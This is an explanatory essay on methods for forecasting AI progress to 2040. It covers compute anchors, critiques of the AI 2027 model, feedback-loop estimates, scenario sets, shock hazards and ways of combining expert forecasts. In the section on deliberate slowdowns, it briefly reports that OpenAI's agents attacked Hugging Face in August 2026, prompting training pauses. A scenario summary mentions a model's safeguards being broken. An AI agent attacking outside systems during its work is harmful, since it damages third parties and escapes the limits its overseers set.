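The simulation requires an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. In the December 2025 version, the modeller bases this estimate on METR's time horizon by relating past horizons to effective compute, choosing the horizon an Automated Coder would need, and extending the relationship to that point. The simulation then calculates when a company will have enough effective compute, allowing for growth in chips and staff and for AI's own help with research.

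Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge serious weaknesses in this method. It is unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. Forecasters also disagree about whether successive doublings of the horizon get easier. In December, Daniel Kokotajlo assumed that they don't and left his other settings unchanged, which delayed the Automated Coder's projected arrival by five years.

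In August 2026 they added two other ways to set the requirement, based on coding uplift and on revenue. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the simplest version of the method subtracts 1 and assumes that the remainder grows exponentially:

months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

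Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The formula gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months. (The full model requires an uplift of 32 in the median case, but the group thinks that is slightly too high.)

Current uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated 4 on average, which Lifland and colleagues think was probably an overestimate. With Kokotajlo's other values, a current uplift of 1.2 puts the Automated Coder 33 months away, and an uplift of 4 puts it 13 months away. The doubling time is also uncertain. Anthropic's surveys imply about 3.5 months after a correction for one unusually strong model, and a constant bias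 in the answers would affect this figure less than the uplift estimate.

AI revenue is easier to count than coding uplift, but it is a weaker guide to capability because revenue trends change often and it's unclear what revenue would correspond to AGI. The group noted both problems. In December it had described a simple extrapolation in which revenue of about $20 billion grows 4.1-fold a year and reaches $100 trillion, close to the output of the world economy, after about six years.

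The three anchors gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which Lifland and colleagues find somewhat encouraging. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the forecasts were independent, but the same simulation turns each anchor into a date, and the same three people chose the settings.

### Davidson's model and GATE

Tom Davidson's 2023 model and Epoch AI's GATE are earlier simulations of the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. AI Futures Project, which has a competing model, describes both as dividing AI research into many tasks, with AI automating a larger share as effective compute grows. That share and the compute available for experiments and for running AI workers determine research effort, which a Jones-type law converts into software efficiency.

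| | Davidson's model and GATE | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the compute requirement | Comparison with the human brain | Time horizon, coding uplift or revenue |
| Path of automation | A rising share of many research tasks | Coding, then research taste |
| Research that AI speeds up | Software and hardware | Software only |
| Period after full automation | Simulated, but not a main purpose | A main purpose |

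Benchmarks are better evidence than the brain about what current AI methods need, so the AI Futures Model has the better starting point. But it leaves out AI that designs better chips, builds them faster or automates the wider economy. Largely to correct for this, Lifland used his judgement to raise the chance of superintelligence within three years of the Automated Coder from the simulated 43% to 60%.

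Davidson's model also shows how much a forecast depends on its inputs. It originally predicted AGI in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had expected, and with the newer data the same model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE gives 2034 with its median settings.

### titotal's critique of the AI 2027 model

Sarma and colleagues argue that outsiders should test influential AI models as rigorously as they test climate models. In 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, did this for the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, working through its code in their spare time. titotal concluded that the model's structure was highly questionable, that its developers had done very little to check it against data, and that their write-up misrepresented parts of the code.

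The most serious objection concerned the shape of the curve. Forecasters gave about a 40% chance to a version in which the 80% time horizon started at 15 minutes and first doubled in 4.5 months, with each further doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. Such a curve reaches infinity after 45 months, regardless of the starting horizon or the horizon a superhuman coder needs. Changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds still gave a most likely arrival date in mid-2026. The model also included no uncertainty in the starting horizon or the 10% figure, although the 10% figure was one of its most influential numbers.

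titotal found the arguments for this curve weak. One was that companies had begun to release models sooner after training them. But if the delay is shrinking, release dates make progress look faster than it really is, so the argument pointed the wrong way. A better argument is that AI which outperforms humans on tasks of every length has, in effect, an infinite horizon, so the curve has to shoot upwards eventually. That does not establish when this will happen or justify 10% per doubling.

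Lifland read the critique before publication to check for factual errors. He disagreed with titotal about method but accepted some of the criticisms, agreed to remove the argument about release delays, and promised other changes to the write-up. In his revised model of June 2025, he treated the 10% figure as uncertain. titotal considered the new version an improvement but thought most of the objections still applied.

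The replacement model of December 2025 corrected a deeper mistake. The old one had assumed that doubling the speed of research would double the growth of software efficiency forever. In the research law, this amounts to setting β to zero, so that ideas never get harder to find. AI Futures Project says it had not noticed the assumption. The new model also included compute for experiments and fixed a bug that had exaggerated the help from early AI systems. With Lifland's median settings, the changes moved the date for a superhuman coder about five years later:

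| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before full coding automation | 2 years |
| Compute as a limit on experiments | 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Other parameter estimates | 1 year |

The time horizon still accelerates in the new model's median settings, but users can now choose an exponential or slower curve. Since August 2026 they can also use the uplift anchor, which is much less sensitive to this choice.

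### Estimates of the loop's strength

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure how close the loop is to the threshold. They split φ into two quantities that researchers can estimate separately, using the Epoch Capabilities Index as the measure of capability:

strength = return to research × rise in research effort per index point × index points per unit of log efficiency

They set the return to research at 1 because they estimated that efficiency and research effort were both tripling each year. Across past models, the index rose by about 6.5 points each time training compute grew by a factor of 2.7 (one unit of natural logarithm), and they assumed that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. The loop then sustains itself if one extra index point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the upgrade would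 have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to sustain the loop.

Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. If the fourfold uplift in Anthropic's survey is right, each point made engineers about 9% faster (ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087), and the strength of the loop would be about 0.56. The paper, dated September 2026, therefore found that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, although it was probably getting stronger.

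This conclusion depends on the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. The threefold figure covers only pretraining, the initial phase in which a model learns from large amounts of text. The same paper also cites an estimate of tenfold a year for the whole training process. If research effort still triples, that figure lowers the threshold to about 7%, and the loop would already be self-sustaining. With Epoch AI's estimate of sixfold, the threshold is 9.4%, just above the estimated gain.

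Two errors probably work in the opposite direction. The fourfold uplift is very likely too high, and uplift on human tasks overstates the gain in total research effort because research also depends on compute. If the true gain in research effort since early 2025 was twofold, each index point added only 4.3%, which is too little to reach the threshold even with tenfold growth in efficiency. The finding is therefore a reasonable central estimate, but it does not show that the loop is safely below the threshold.

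Acceleration could also be temporary or narrow. If AI improves only some of the steps in training a model, the others will come to account for most of the cost. A step that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can at most double in efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish capabilities that help with AI research from those that matter to the wider economy. AI might rapidly get better at optimising code, where a computer can check the result, without improving as quickly at work that requires judgement. However, better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and this could produce acceleration even if better algorithms alone could not.

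Later evidence suggests a stronger effect than the modellers expected. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress at Anthropic 1.7-fold, based on METR's November 2026 estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Even their most aggressive August forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. A 1.7-fold speed-up also implies a much larger gain in labour, 5.7-fold in the bottleneck example with ρ = −1.

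A 1.7-fold speed-up could come from a loop below or above the threshold, and a single measurement isn't enough to tell which. With steady growth in the other inputs, a loop of strength 0.41 would eventually produce this speed-up, because 1 / (1 − 0.41) is about 1.7. Progress would then settle at the higher rate instead of accelerating further. With a loop above the threshold, the speed-up could pass through 1.7 and keep rising.

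*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives a naive extrapolation that reaches superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. It can compound without extra growth in hardware or other inputs only if the loop is above the threshold. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though much of METR's evidence came from tasks with clear answers. METR also cautioned that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the key stages of training entirely on its own, according to *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare* (Știrile ProTV).

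## Building scenarios, with room for decisions and shocks

The equations for compute, research and adoption have no term for a government that bans large training runs or a war that stops chip exports. Either event could matter more by 2040 than the exact value of a growth rate. Modellers who want to allow for such events usually start from scenarios, and institutional teams build these in roughly the same way:

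1. List the uncertainties that could noticeably change the outcome.
2. Keep those that are both important and unsettled. An important factor that is already settled belongs in every scenario.
3. Give each remaining uncertainty a few possible outcomes, and combine them.
4. Discard the combinations that contradict themselves.
5. Write each remaining path with dated intermediate events, so that readers can check early whether the world is following it.

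### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

The UK Government Office for Science developed its first set of AI scenarios in 2023 with help from more than 70 experts. It chose five uncertainties (capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics) and gave each two extreme outcomes for 2030, which made 32 combinations. The team checked every pair of outcomes for consistency and removed the incoherent combinations, which left 13. The experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. Since they weren't voting on likelihood, a probable scenario could lose if it resembled another on the list.

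For the June 2026 scenarios, the Office separated job losses from adoption, to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with how it affects employment. This resulted in six uncertainties, and the Office scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on each of them. A high score for distribution means many companies and countries compete at the frontier.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
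|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios have the same capability score. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks and unemployment remains stable, while in Transformation Economy unemployment reaches recession levels. The Government Office for Science added Augmented Growth as a new theme for balance. Its earlier set, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), had titles such as "AI Disappoints" and "AI Disrupts the Workforce".

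The scenarios leave out any response by the UK government, because departments use them to test possible responses. They also leave out the combination of very capable AI and slow adoption, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect and which matters for a model to 2040. Every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of at least 4. The Office acknowledges that it generally assumed higher capability would drive higher adoption, and that the opposite could happen. No scenario has AI progress stalling completely, since even a capability score of 1 means systems substantially better than those of 2026.

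### Nine yes-or-no questions

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, started with 25 parameters and kept nine that were relevant to major decisions and as independent of one another as possible. It dropped job losses, for example, because they depend largely on how autonomous AI systems become. It turned each of the nine into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can at least triple the pace of AI research and development as a whole. The nine questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations of answers.

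Excluding a single pair of answers removes a quarter of the combinations, or 128. CFG excluded an all-out race between the American and Chinese governments without automated AI research, because it judged that AI would probably not become a national security priority without the gains from automation. This may be too strict, because a government could start racing when it merely expects automated research. CFG also excluded scenarios without an international agreement in which one developer is a year ahead of all competitors but the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. These two conditions contradict each other if the leading developer is American, but the exclusion also removes scenarios in which it is Chinese.

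CFG also left out worlds in which powerful open-weight models (those anyone can download and modify) cause no large-scale misuse. It did so "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. Readers therefore can't estimate the probability of misuse by counting the scenarios that contain it. CFG considered adding likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted readers to think through each path.

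CFG's *The future of AI* presents its five scenarios along two axes: whether progress is fast or gradual, and whether one dominant actor or several competing ones control advanced AI. The axes are a guide for readers. They could not have produced the five scenarios, because two axes with two positions each allow only four combinations. Each scenario has two endings.

Dated events let readers check a scenario against what happens. In the scenario called "Plateau", a shortage of data and investment is preventing companies from training ever-larger models by late 2026. In early 2027, the leading company gambles on a training run with five times the compute of any public model. In one ending, the run brings only modest gains and AI shares crash. In the other, it succeeds, a rival releases a comparable open-weight model, and by December 2027 a research collective has broken that model's safeguards.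 In reality, capital spending kept growing fast in 2026, so a reader could tell within two years of the scenario's completion that the world had diverged from it.

### Four growth rules from the OECD

In February 2026, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026). The paper combines a literature review with interviews of nine technical experts and ties each trajectory to a rule for extending the time horizon. For software tasks, it starts from a time horizon of 137 minutes and a doubling time of seven months.

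| Path | Rule | Software tasks completed half the time in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | The horizon doubles once more and then stays flat | 4 hours |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Progress continues | The doubling time stays the same | About a month |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | More than a month |

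Hobbs and colleagues count a month as 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours, which is more than four months of full-time work. They call the 10% in the last rule relatively arbitrary. The accelerated path would reach the same capabilities in 2027 if the figure were 30%, in 2034 if it were 3%, and in 2037 with no acceleration.

The paper gives no probabilities because its team considered the uncertainty too great. The interviewed experts mostly expected something between "slows" and "continues", but all of them found a wide range of outcomes plausible. The paper focuses on capability, so a reader has to work out the effects on jobs or politics separately. The paths also don't cover every case. For example, progress could continue until 2027 and then stop.

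The paper's evidence ends in October 2025, and its lowest path, "progress stalls", was soon out of date. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in the month the paper was published, and even the low end of the estimate for that model's time horizon is above the path's four-hour limit for 2030. Progress could still stall at a higher level. A modeller can keep a path from going out of date in this way by defining it by its growth from a fixed date instead of by the level it reaches.

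### The price of detail

Unlike these sets, a detailed story such as *AI 2027* follows a single path. With ten independent steps at 80% each, instead of the five details in the earlier example, the chance that all of them happen is

0.8¹⁰ = 0.107, or about 11%

The steps in a real story usually depend on one another. If AI automates coding, for example, it is also more likely to speed up research. In the extreme case where all ten steps happen together or not at all, the whole story has the same 80% chance as each step. A story whose steps reinforce one another therefore has a probability between 11% and 80%. Its writers should estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened.

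A story with an 11% chance of being right in every step can still be the most likely single path. If it has ten independent steps, each 80% likely, then any particular story in which exactly one step fails has a chance of 0.8⁹ × 0.2, or 2.7%. The chance that at least eight of the ten steps happen is 68%, so readers may learn a good deal about the rough shape of the future from a story that is very likely to be wrong somewhere.

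*AI 2040*, the post that launched the AI Futures Project's next long scenario, explains that the whole point of *AI 2027* was to work events out step by step instead of relying on abstractions such as doom or utopia. One commenter on the post had found this missing from other predictions and had kept asking what the chain of events was supposed to be. That is a good reason to write such a story, but a single story cannot serve as a whole model because it doesn't describe what happens in the other 89% of cases.

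### Defining the three branches

The branches of the illustrative model must exclude one another and together cover every possible outcome. Broad definitions make this possible, because each branch then includes thousands of detailed stories. A single measurement separates the branches, the rise in the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030, with both scores taken from the same edition. The thresholds are invented for teaching.

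| Branch | Rise over four years | Average per year | Example of a path, with dated events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | Less than 40 points | Less than 10 | 2027: lenders reject several large data centres. 2028: capital spending falls. 2029: the largest training run is no bigger than the year before. |
| Trend | 40 to 80 points | 10 to 20 | 2027: growth in spending slows but stays high. 2028: better algorithms make up for the lost compute. 2030: AI completes long software projects but still needs direction. |
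| Feedback | More than 80 points | More than 20 | 2027: outside evaluators find that AI has tripled the pace of research at two companies. 2028: the index rises 25 points in a year. 2030: people no longer choose most experiments. |

The recent rate of 14 points a year would give a rise of 56 points, well inside the trend branch. Naam's rule equates each doubling of the 80% time horizon with five points, so the thresholds of 10 and 20 points a year correspond to doubling times of six and three months. A return to the longer record's seven-month doubling time would therefore count as a slowdown.

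Every possible result belongs to exactly one branch, including a drop in the score after a worldwide ban. The example paths don't affect the classification, and the feedback branch is named after the most likely cause of such a rise. The trend branch can also include strong feedback, if AI speeds up research just enough to offset slower growth in compute.

Four years is short enough for the modeller to learn the answer well before 2040. For 2031 to 2040, the modeller can divide each branch again by the same yearly rates, which gives nine paths. The Government Office for Science takes a looser approach, describing 2030 in detail and adding a short outlook to 2040, with a warning that outcomes become much less certain. Its outlook for the Slow Burn scenario includes a sudden breakthrough that catches institutions unprepared. In the illustrative model, that path would be a slowdown followed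 by a decade of fast growth.

### When people decide to slow down

AI development can slow because chips are scarce or because people decide to slow it. In August 2026, after its agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models. According to the Associated Press, it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

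Short pauses have little direct effect on a long-range forecast. At 14 points a year, the Epoch index rises about half a point in two weeks, which is too little to measure. The effect is smaller if only one company stops, because the index records the best model from any company. A year-long pause by every leading developer could reduce a four-year rise of 50 points to about 36, which belongs to the slowdown branch.

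Many forecasts assume that nobody will slow AI down on purpose. A forecaster who makes this a condition has to define a slowdown. If any pause breaks the condition, the events of August 2026 cancelled every such forecast, and nobody can score them. A workable rule might be that the condition holds unless at least two of the three leading developers stop training their largest models for three months or longer, by choice or by law.

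The unconditional forecast then follows from the formula that combines conditional ones. Suppose a milestone has a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2029 without a deliberate slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and that the chance of such a slowdown is 20% (all invented). The unconditional probability is

0.4 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.34

If one forecaster publishes the 40% and another publishes the 34%, they may still agree about everything. Readers who overlook the condition will think the forecasters disagree about technology.

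### A plan with dates in it

AI Futures Project calls *AI 2040: Plan A* "a recommendation, not a prediction", though its dated title and detailed story make it look like a forecast. In the story, the American and Chinese governments take decisive action that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The Government Office for Science calls this kind of exercise backcasting, in which planners choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead to it.

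The reader who praised the scenario's detail also criticised its politics. In this reader's view, the plan assumes that by 2028 political leaders will have accepted that a race to superintelligence is under way and that AI policy must therefore be part of China policy, whereas most politicians treat the two as separate issues. The reader also wanted a scenario in which the American government takes over the AI companies, which it has the legal means and political motives to do.

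AI Futures Project partly answers this criticism by claiming only that the plan is "plausible enough to aim for", since a recommendation doesn't have to be likely. But the criticism is about whether the plan is that plausible. The missing government takeover is also not far-fetched, since the Government Office for Science includes possible nationalisation of American AI companies in its outlook for Transformation Economy.

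Plan A describes an agreement between the two governments, an event to which a modeller can assign a probability. It also gives one group's estimate of the size of the agreement's effect, which is ten years. It would be a mistake to use 2040 as the date when the group expects superintelligence, because that date comes from the group's advice rather than its forecast.

### Rare shocks over fourteen years

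An event that is unlikely in any one year may be fairly likely over the whole period. The usual tool is a hazard, the probability that the event happens in a given year if it hasn't happened yet. With a constant hazard h, the chance of at least one event in n years is

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

For an annual hazard of 3% over 14 years, this gives 1 − 0.97¹⁴ = 35%. Adding the annual hazards would give 42%, which is too high because it counts futures with several such events more than once. Over the four years that decide the branches, the chance is 11%.

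Even if each kind of shock is rare, at least one is more likely than not to happen by 2040. Suppose the annual chance is 3% for a war that interrupts chip exports, 5% for a financial crash that stops AI investment, and 2% for an AI accident that makes governments intervene (these figures are again invented). If the three are independent, the chance that none happens in 14 years is (0.97 × 0.95 × 0.98)¹⁴, or 24%, so a model that leaves out all three covers only about a quarter of the probability.

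The modeller still needs to estimate each shock's effect, which depends partly on when it happens. A war in 2028 could delay several generations of chips, while one in 2039 would hardly change what AI systems can do in 2040. The direction of the effect may also be uncertain. CFG's scenarios include a major AI incident that sharply slows the growth of training compute and an invasion of Taiwan that slows it by disrupting supply chains. In an ending of "Plateau", a wave of AI-driven cyberattacks instead speeds up that growth because companies rush to build models for defence.

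A constant hazard is a simplification, because tension between countries rises and falls. It also leaves out uncertainty about the hazard itself. If 1% and 5% a year are equally plausible, the chance of the event over 14 years is the average of 13% and 51%, or 32%, close to the result for a steady 3%. But several years without the event would be evidence for the lower value, so the modeller should reduce the estimate for the remaining years.

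### Forecasts that change what happens

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for a decade. In 1975 he changed the interval to two years. Chip makers came to treat this forecast, known as Moore's law, as a deadline. A company that planned for slower progress had to expect competitors to overtake it, and from the 1990s the industry published joint roadmaps of what equipment makers would have to deliver to keep up the pace. The forecast helped the industry coordinate the work that made it come true, which was possible only because physics allowed the improvements.

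A forecast can also prevent the outcome it predicts. If a warning of fast AI progress leads governments to restrict training, progress slows and the warning looks mistaken. The Government Office for Science avoids part of this problem by leaving the British response out of its scenarios. AI Futures Project wants to influence governments in this way, because if they followed Plan A, they would prevent the superintelligence that the story otherwise places in 2030.

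A forecaster who can estimate the reaction can include it. Let p be the published probability of a milestone by 2030. Suppose that without any publication the chance would be 30%, and that publishing p attracts investment that raises it to 0.3 + 0.2p. The forecaster needs a number that is still right after people have read it:

p = 0.3 + 0.2p, so p = 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375

For a warning that causes restrictions, the chance might instead be 0.6 − 0.4p, and the consistent answer is 0.6 / 1.4, or 43%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the size of a real reaction this precisely. Most forecasts have too few readers for the reaction to matter. When a forecast reaches ministers or large investors, the forecaster should publish both the final probability and the probability if nobody reacted, so that a later reader can tell a wrong forecast from a warning that people acted on.

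## Putting probabilities on the scenarios

Most of the AI scenarios described so far have no probabilities, because their creators chose not to assign any. Corporate planners and climate scientists have argued for decades about whether it is wise to leave probabilities out of scenarios.

### The case against

The oil company Shell did much to establish the tradition of leaving probabilities out of scenarios. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) describes a computer system that Shell introduced in 1965 to plan its cash flow six years ahead. The system got a lot wrong even over that period, and Shell shut it down in the early 1970s. Shell's scenario planners avoided probabilities and asked only that each story be plausible.

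Pierre Wack, who led that work, explained the reason in *Scenarios* (1985), an article for managers. He argued that forecasts are dangerous because they are often right. Forecasters usually assume that tomorrow will resemble today, so they fail when a large change makes a company's whole strategy obsolete. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent forecasters was for the American economy to grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

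Climate scientists had a similar dispute after the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 emissions scenarios in 2000 and declined to say how likely any of them was. In *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001) argued that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which is most likely.

*Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) develops the argument further. It calls a problem deeply uncertain when decision-makers don't know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how probable its inputs are, or how to rank the outcomes. Experts' probabilities may then be inaccurate, and decision-makers tend to believe the ones that suit their values. AI development to 2040 fits this definition of deep uncertainty well.

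In their alternative, analysts start with a policy, simulate thousands of futures, find those in which the policy fails, and work out how probable these would have to be for another policy to be the better choice. Suppose a retraining scheme costs €1 billion now and would save €5 billion in the feedback branch but nothing in the other two (invented figures). Its expected saving exceeds its cost if the feedback branch has a probability above 20%. The minister in charge only has to judge whether the probability is above that level, not estimate it exactly.

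### The case for

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider took the opposite view in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), arguing that to combat global warming, we must first assess how likely it is. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) summarises the main argument for this view, which is that if experts don't assign probabilities, decision-makers will assign their own, without the techniques experts use to control well-known biases.

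Investors also want probabilities because they value an asset by averaging its future cash flows over the possible outcomes. The EDHEC Climate Institute (2025) points out that they cannot calculate this average without a probability for each outcome. Ordinary financial scenarios often omit probabilities too, but their users can draw on decades of market history, and no comparable history exists for advanced AI.

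Shell's planners did make some judgements of likelihood. In 1973 they called business as usual implausible, which amounts to giving it a very low probability. Shell wanted its scenarios to make managers question their assumptions, and a story can do that without a number. For a model meant to be revised, though, Schneider's side has the better argument, because the modeller has to state a probability before anyone can revise it in light of evidence or score the forecast.

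Lempert and colleagues are still right that a number can look more reliable than it is. A modeller can answer much of their objection by publishing the probabilities and checking whether the decision would change at other plausible values.

### Four sources of judgement

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from a panel that answers new questions about AI every month. The panel includes more than 300 experts, among them AI scientists, economists and policy researchers, and about 60 superforecasters, people who made unusually accurate predictions in earlier forecasting tournaments.

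Under the panel's demanding definition, AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The experts then estimated when this would happen, assuming it happened before 2100.

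AI Impacts surveys a larger but narrower group. Its fourth survey is described in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The survey went to 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. The survey repeated the 2023 survey's questions about tasks and occupations.

Metaculus is a public forecasting website where anyone can enter and revise forecasts. It has separate questions for a "weak" and a "strong" form of AGI, and the strong form includes a robotics test. According to Sarma and colleagues, the forecast dates on such questions have moved from about 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025. The Metaculus figures below come from the site's list of questions.

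| Source | Asked | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Panel agrees AGI exists, given that this happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 1,580 researchers | December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, same survey | December 2024 | Every occupation can be automated | 2098 |
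| Metaculus, about 1,800 forecasters | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | 2028 |
| Metaculus, about 1,900 forecasters | July 2026 | First general AI system | 2032 |

### Why the dates are decades apart

Some of the gap comes from conditions that readers overlook. The experts' median of 2050 applies only if the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. They gave that an 80% chance, so the unconditional probability by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. Their conditional chances of 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065 likewise become 20% and 60%. Interpolating between those points puts the unconditional median at about 2058. This is approximate because it combines the medians of separate answers. AI Impacts uses a different condition, that science continues without major disruption.

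Definitions have a large effect on forecast dates, as the two AI Impacts dates show, but they don't explain why the expert panel's date is later than the survey's 2042. The survey's definition is stricter in most respects, since it includes physical tasks and requires machines to be cheaper than people, so definitions alone should make the panel's date earlier. The panel's date may be later because its event requires a majority to agree, which could take years after a capable system appears. The panel also includes economists and policy researchers, while the survey reached only people who publish on AI.

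Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers that used a looser definition of AGI: a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Under that definition, 22.3% said AGI already existed, and another 43.7% expected it within five years. The sample is too small to support a forecast.

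Forecasters also have different incentives. The head of an AI company may attract investment by predicting rapid progress, a superforecaster has a reputation for accuracy to protect, and an anonymous survey respondent gains little from being right. A survey's sample can also bias its results, even when everyone answers honestly. Portfolio notes that AI Impacts probably reached too few researchers at leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it sampled from.

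The date of a forecast matters because opinions have changed quickly. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters and finds that all of them shortened their estimates in recent years and that none seems especially reliable. AI Impacts published its latest results when the answers were already more than 18 months old. Even before the spring 2026 survey closed, METR had already measured an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours, close to the 3.4 hours that the median expert expected by the end of the year.

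A single median also leaves out most of what a group believes. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found in the panel's first results that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between people and the other half from each person's own uncertainty. A modeller should therefore collect whole distributions, or at least the 25th and 75th percentiles.

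The wording of a probability question needs the same care. In an early question, the panel predicted what share of its members would later describe progress as slow, moderate or rapid. An average answer of 25% for "rapid" could mean that a quarter of the panel will choose it, or that there is a 25% chance that everyone will. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after readers objected to how it had presented the answers.

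### appliedAI's three projections

Unlike these four sources, the appliedAI Institute gives probabilities for a set of branches. Over 36 months, it gives 5% to a plateau, 50% to continued pace and 45% to acceleration. AI tools search for news and signals and draft the current assessment, which the institute's experts review. The latest update and the latest expert review both date from 6 August 2026, so the probabilities predate METR's November estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models.

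The institute's three projections leave a gap, although it says that they exclude one another and cover every case. It describes the plateau as marginal improvement and continued pace as roughly the recent rate, so growth at half the recent rate would fall between the two. Its 5% for the plateau therefore can't be used to estimate the probability of the illustrative model's slowdown branch, which includes any growth below about 70% of the recent rate.

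The institute lists timelines from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind under a heading about expert views in its account of the accelerated projection. These executives know their own systems well, but they have a commercial interest in the timelines they give. A modeller who uses the 45% should check how much it depends on their statements.

The institute's list of policy measures shows how to combine probabilities with the approach Lempert and colleagues favour. Of its 33 measures, 20 are worth taking under any projection, so no revision of the probabilities would affect them. Another eight are worth taking unless there is a plateau, and the institute labels these 95%, the combined probability of the other two projections. Only five depend on accelerated progress.

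### Combining the sources

A modeller can combine forecasts only if they answer the same question. If 2032 and 2050 are forecasts for different events, their average, 2041, is not a forecast for either. The modeller therefore first has to find in each source, or infer from it, a probability for each branch.

The simplest method is a weighted average of the probabilities:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

The weights w add up to 1. They should reflect how much the modeller trusts each source and how much information it adds. Two sources that rely on the same data should together get little more weight than one.

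The other common method averages log odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), and then converts the result back into a probability:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁ ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) + w₂ ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂)) + …

This example combines two invented models with equal weights. In Model A, chips and money limit progress, while in Model B, AI greatly speeds up research. The odds of the feedback branch are 5 to 95 under Model A and 45 to 55 under Model B, and their natural logarithms are −2.94 and −0.20. The logarithms average −1.57, which converts back to a probability of 17.2%.

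With more than two branches, the results of the second method don't add up to 100%. Here they are 21.4%, 50% and 17.2%, a total of 88.6%, so the modeller divides each by 0.886.

| | Slowdown | Trend | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 55% | 5% |
| Model B | 10% | 45% | 45% |
| Average of probabilities | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Average of log odds, rescaled | 24.2% | 56.4% | 19.4% |

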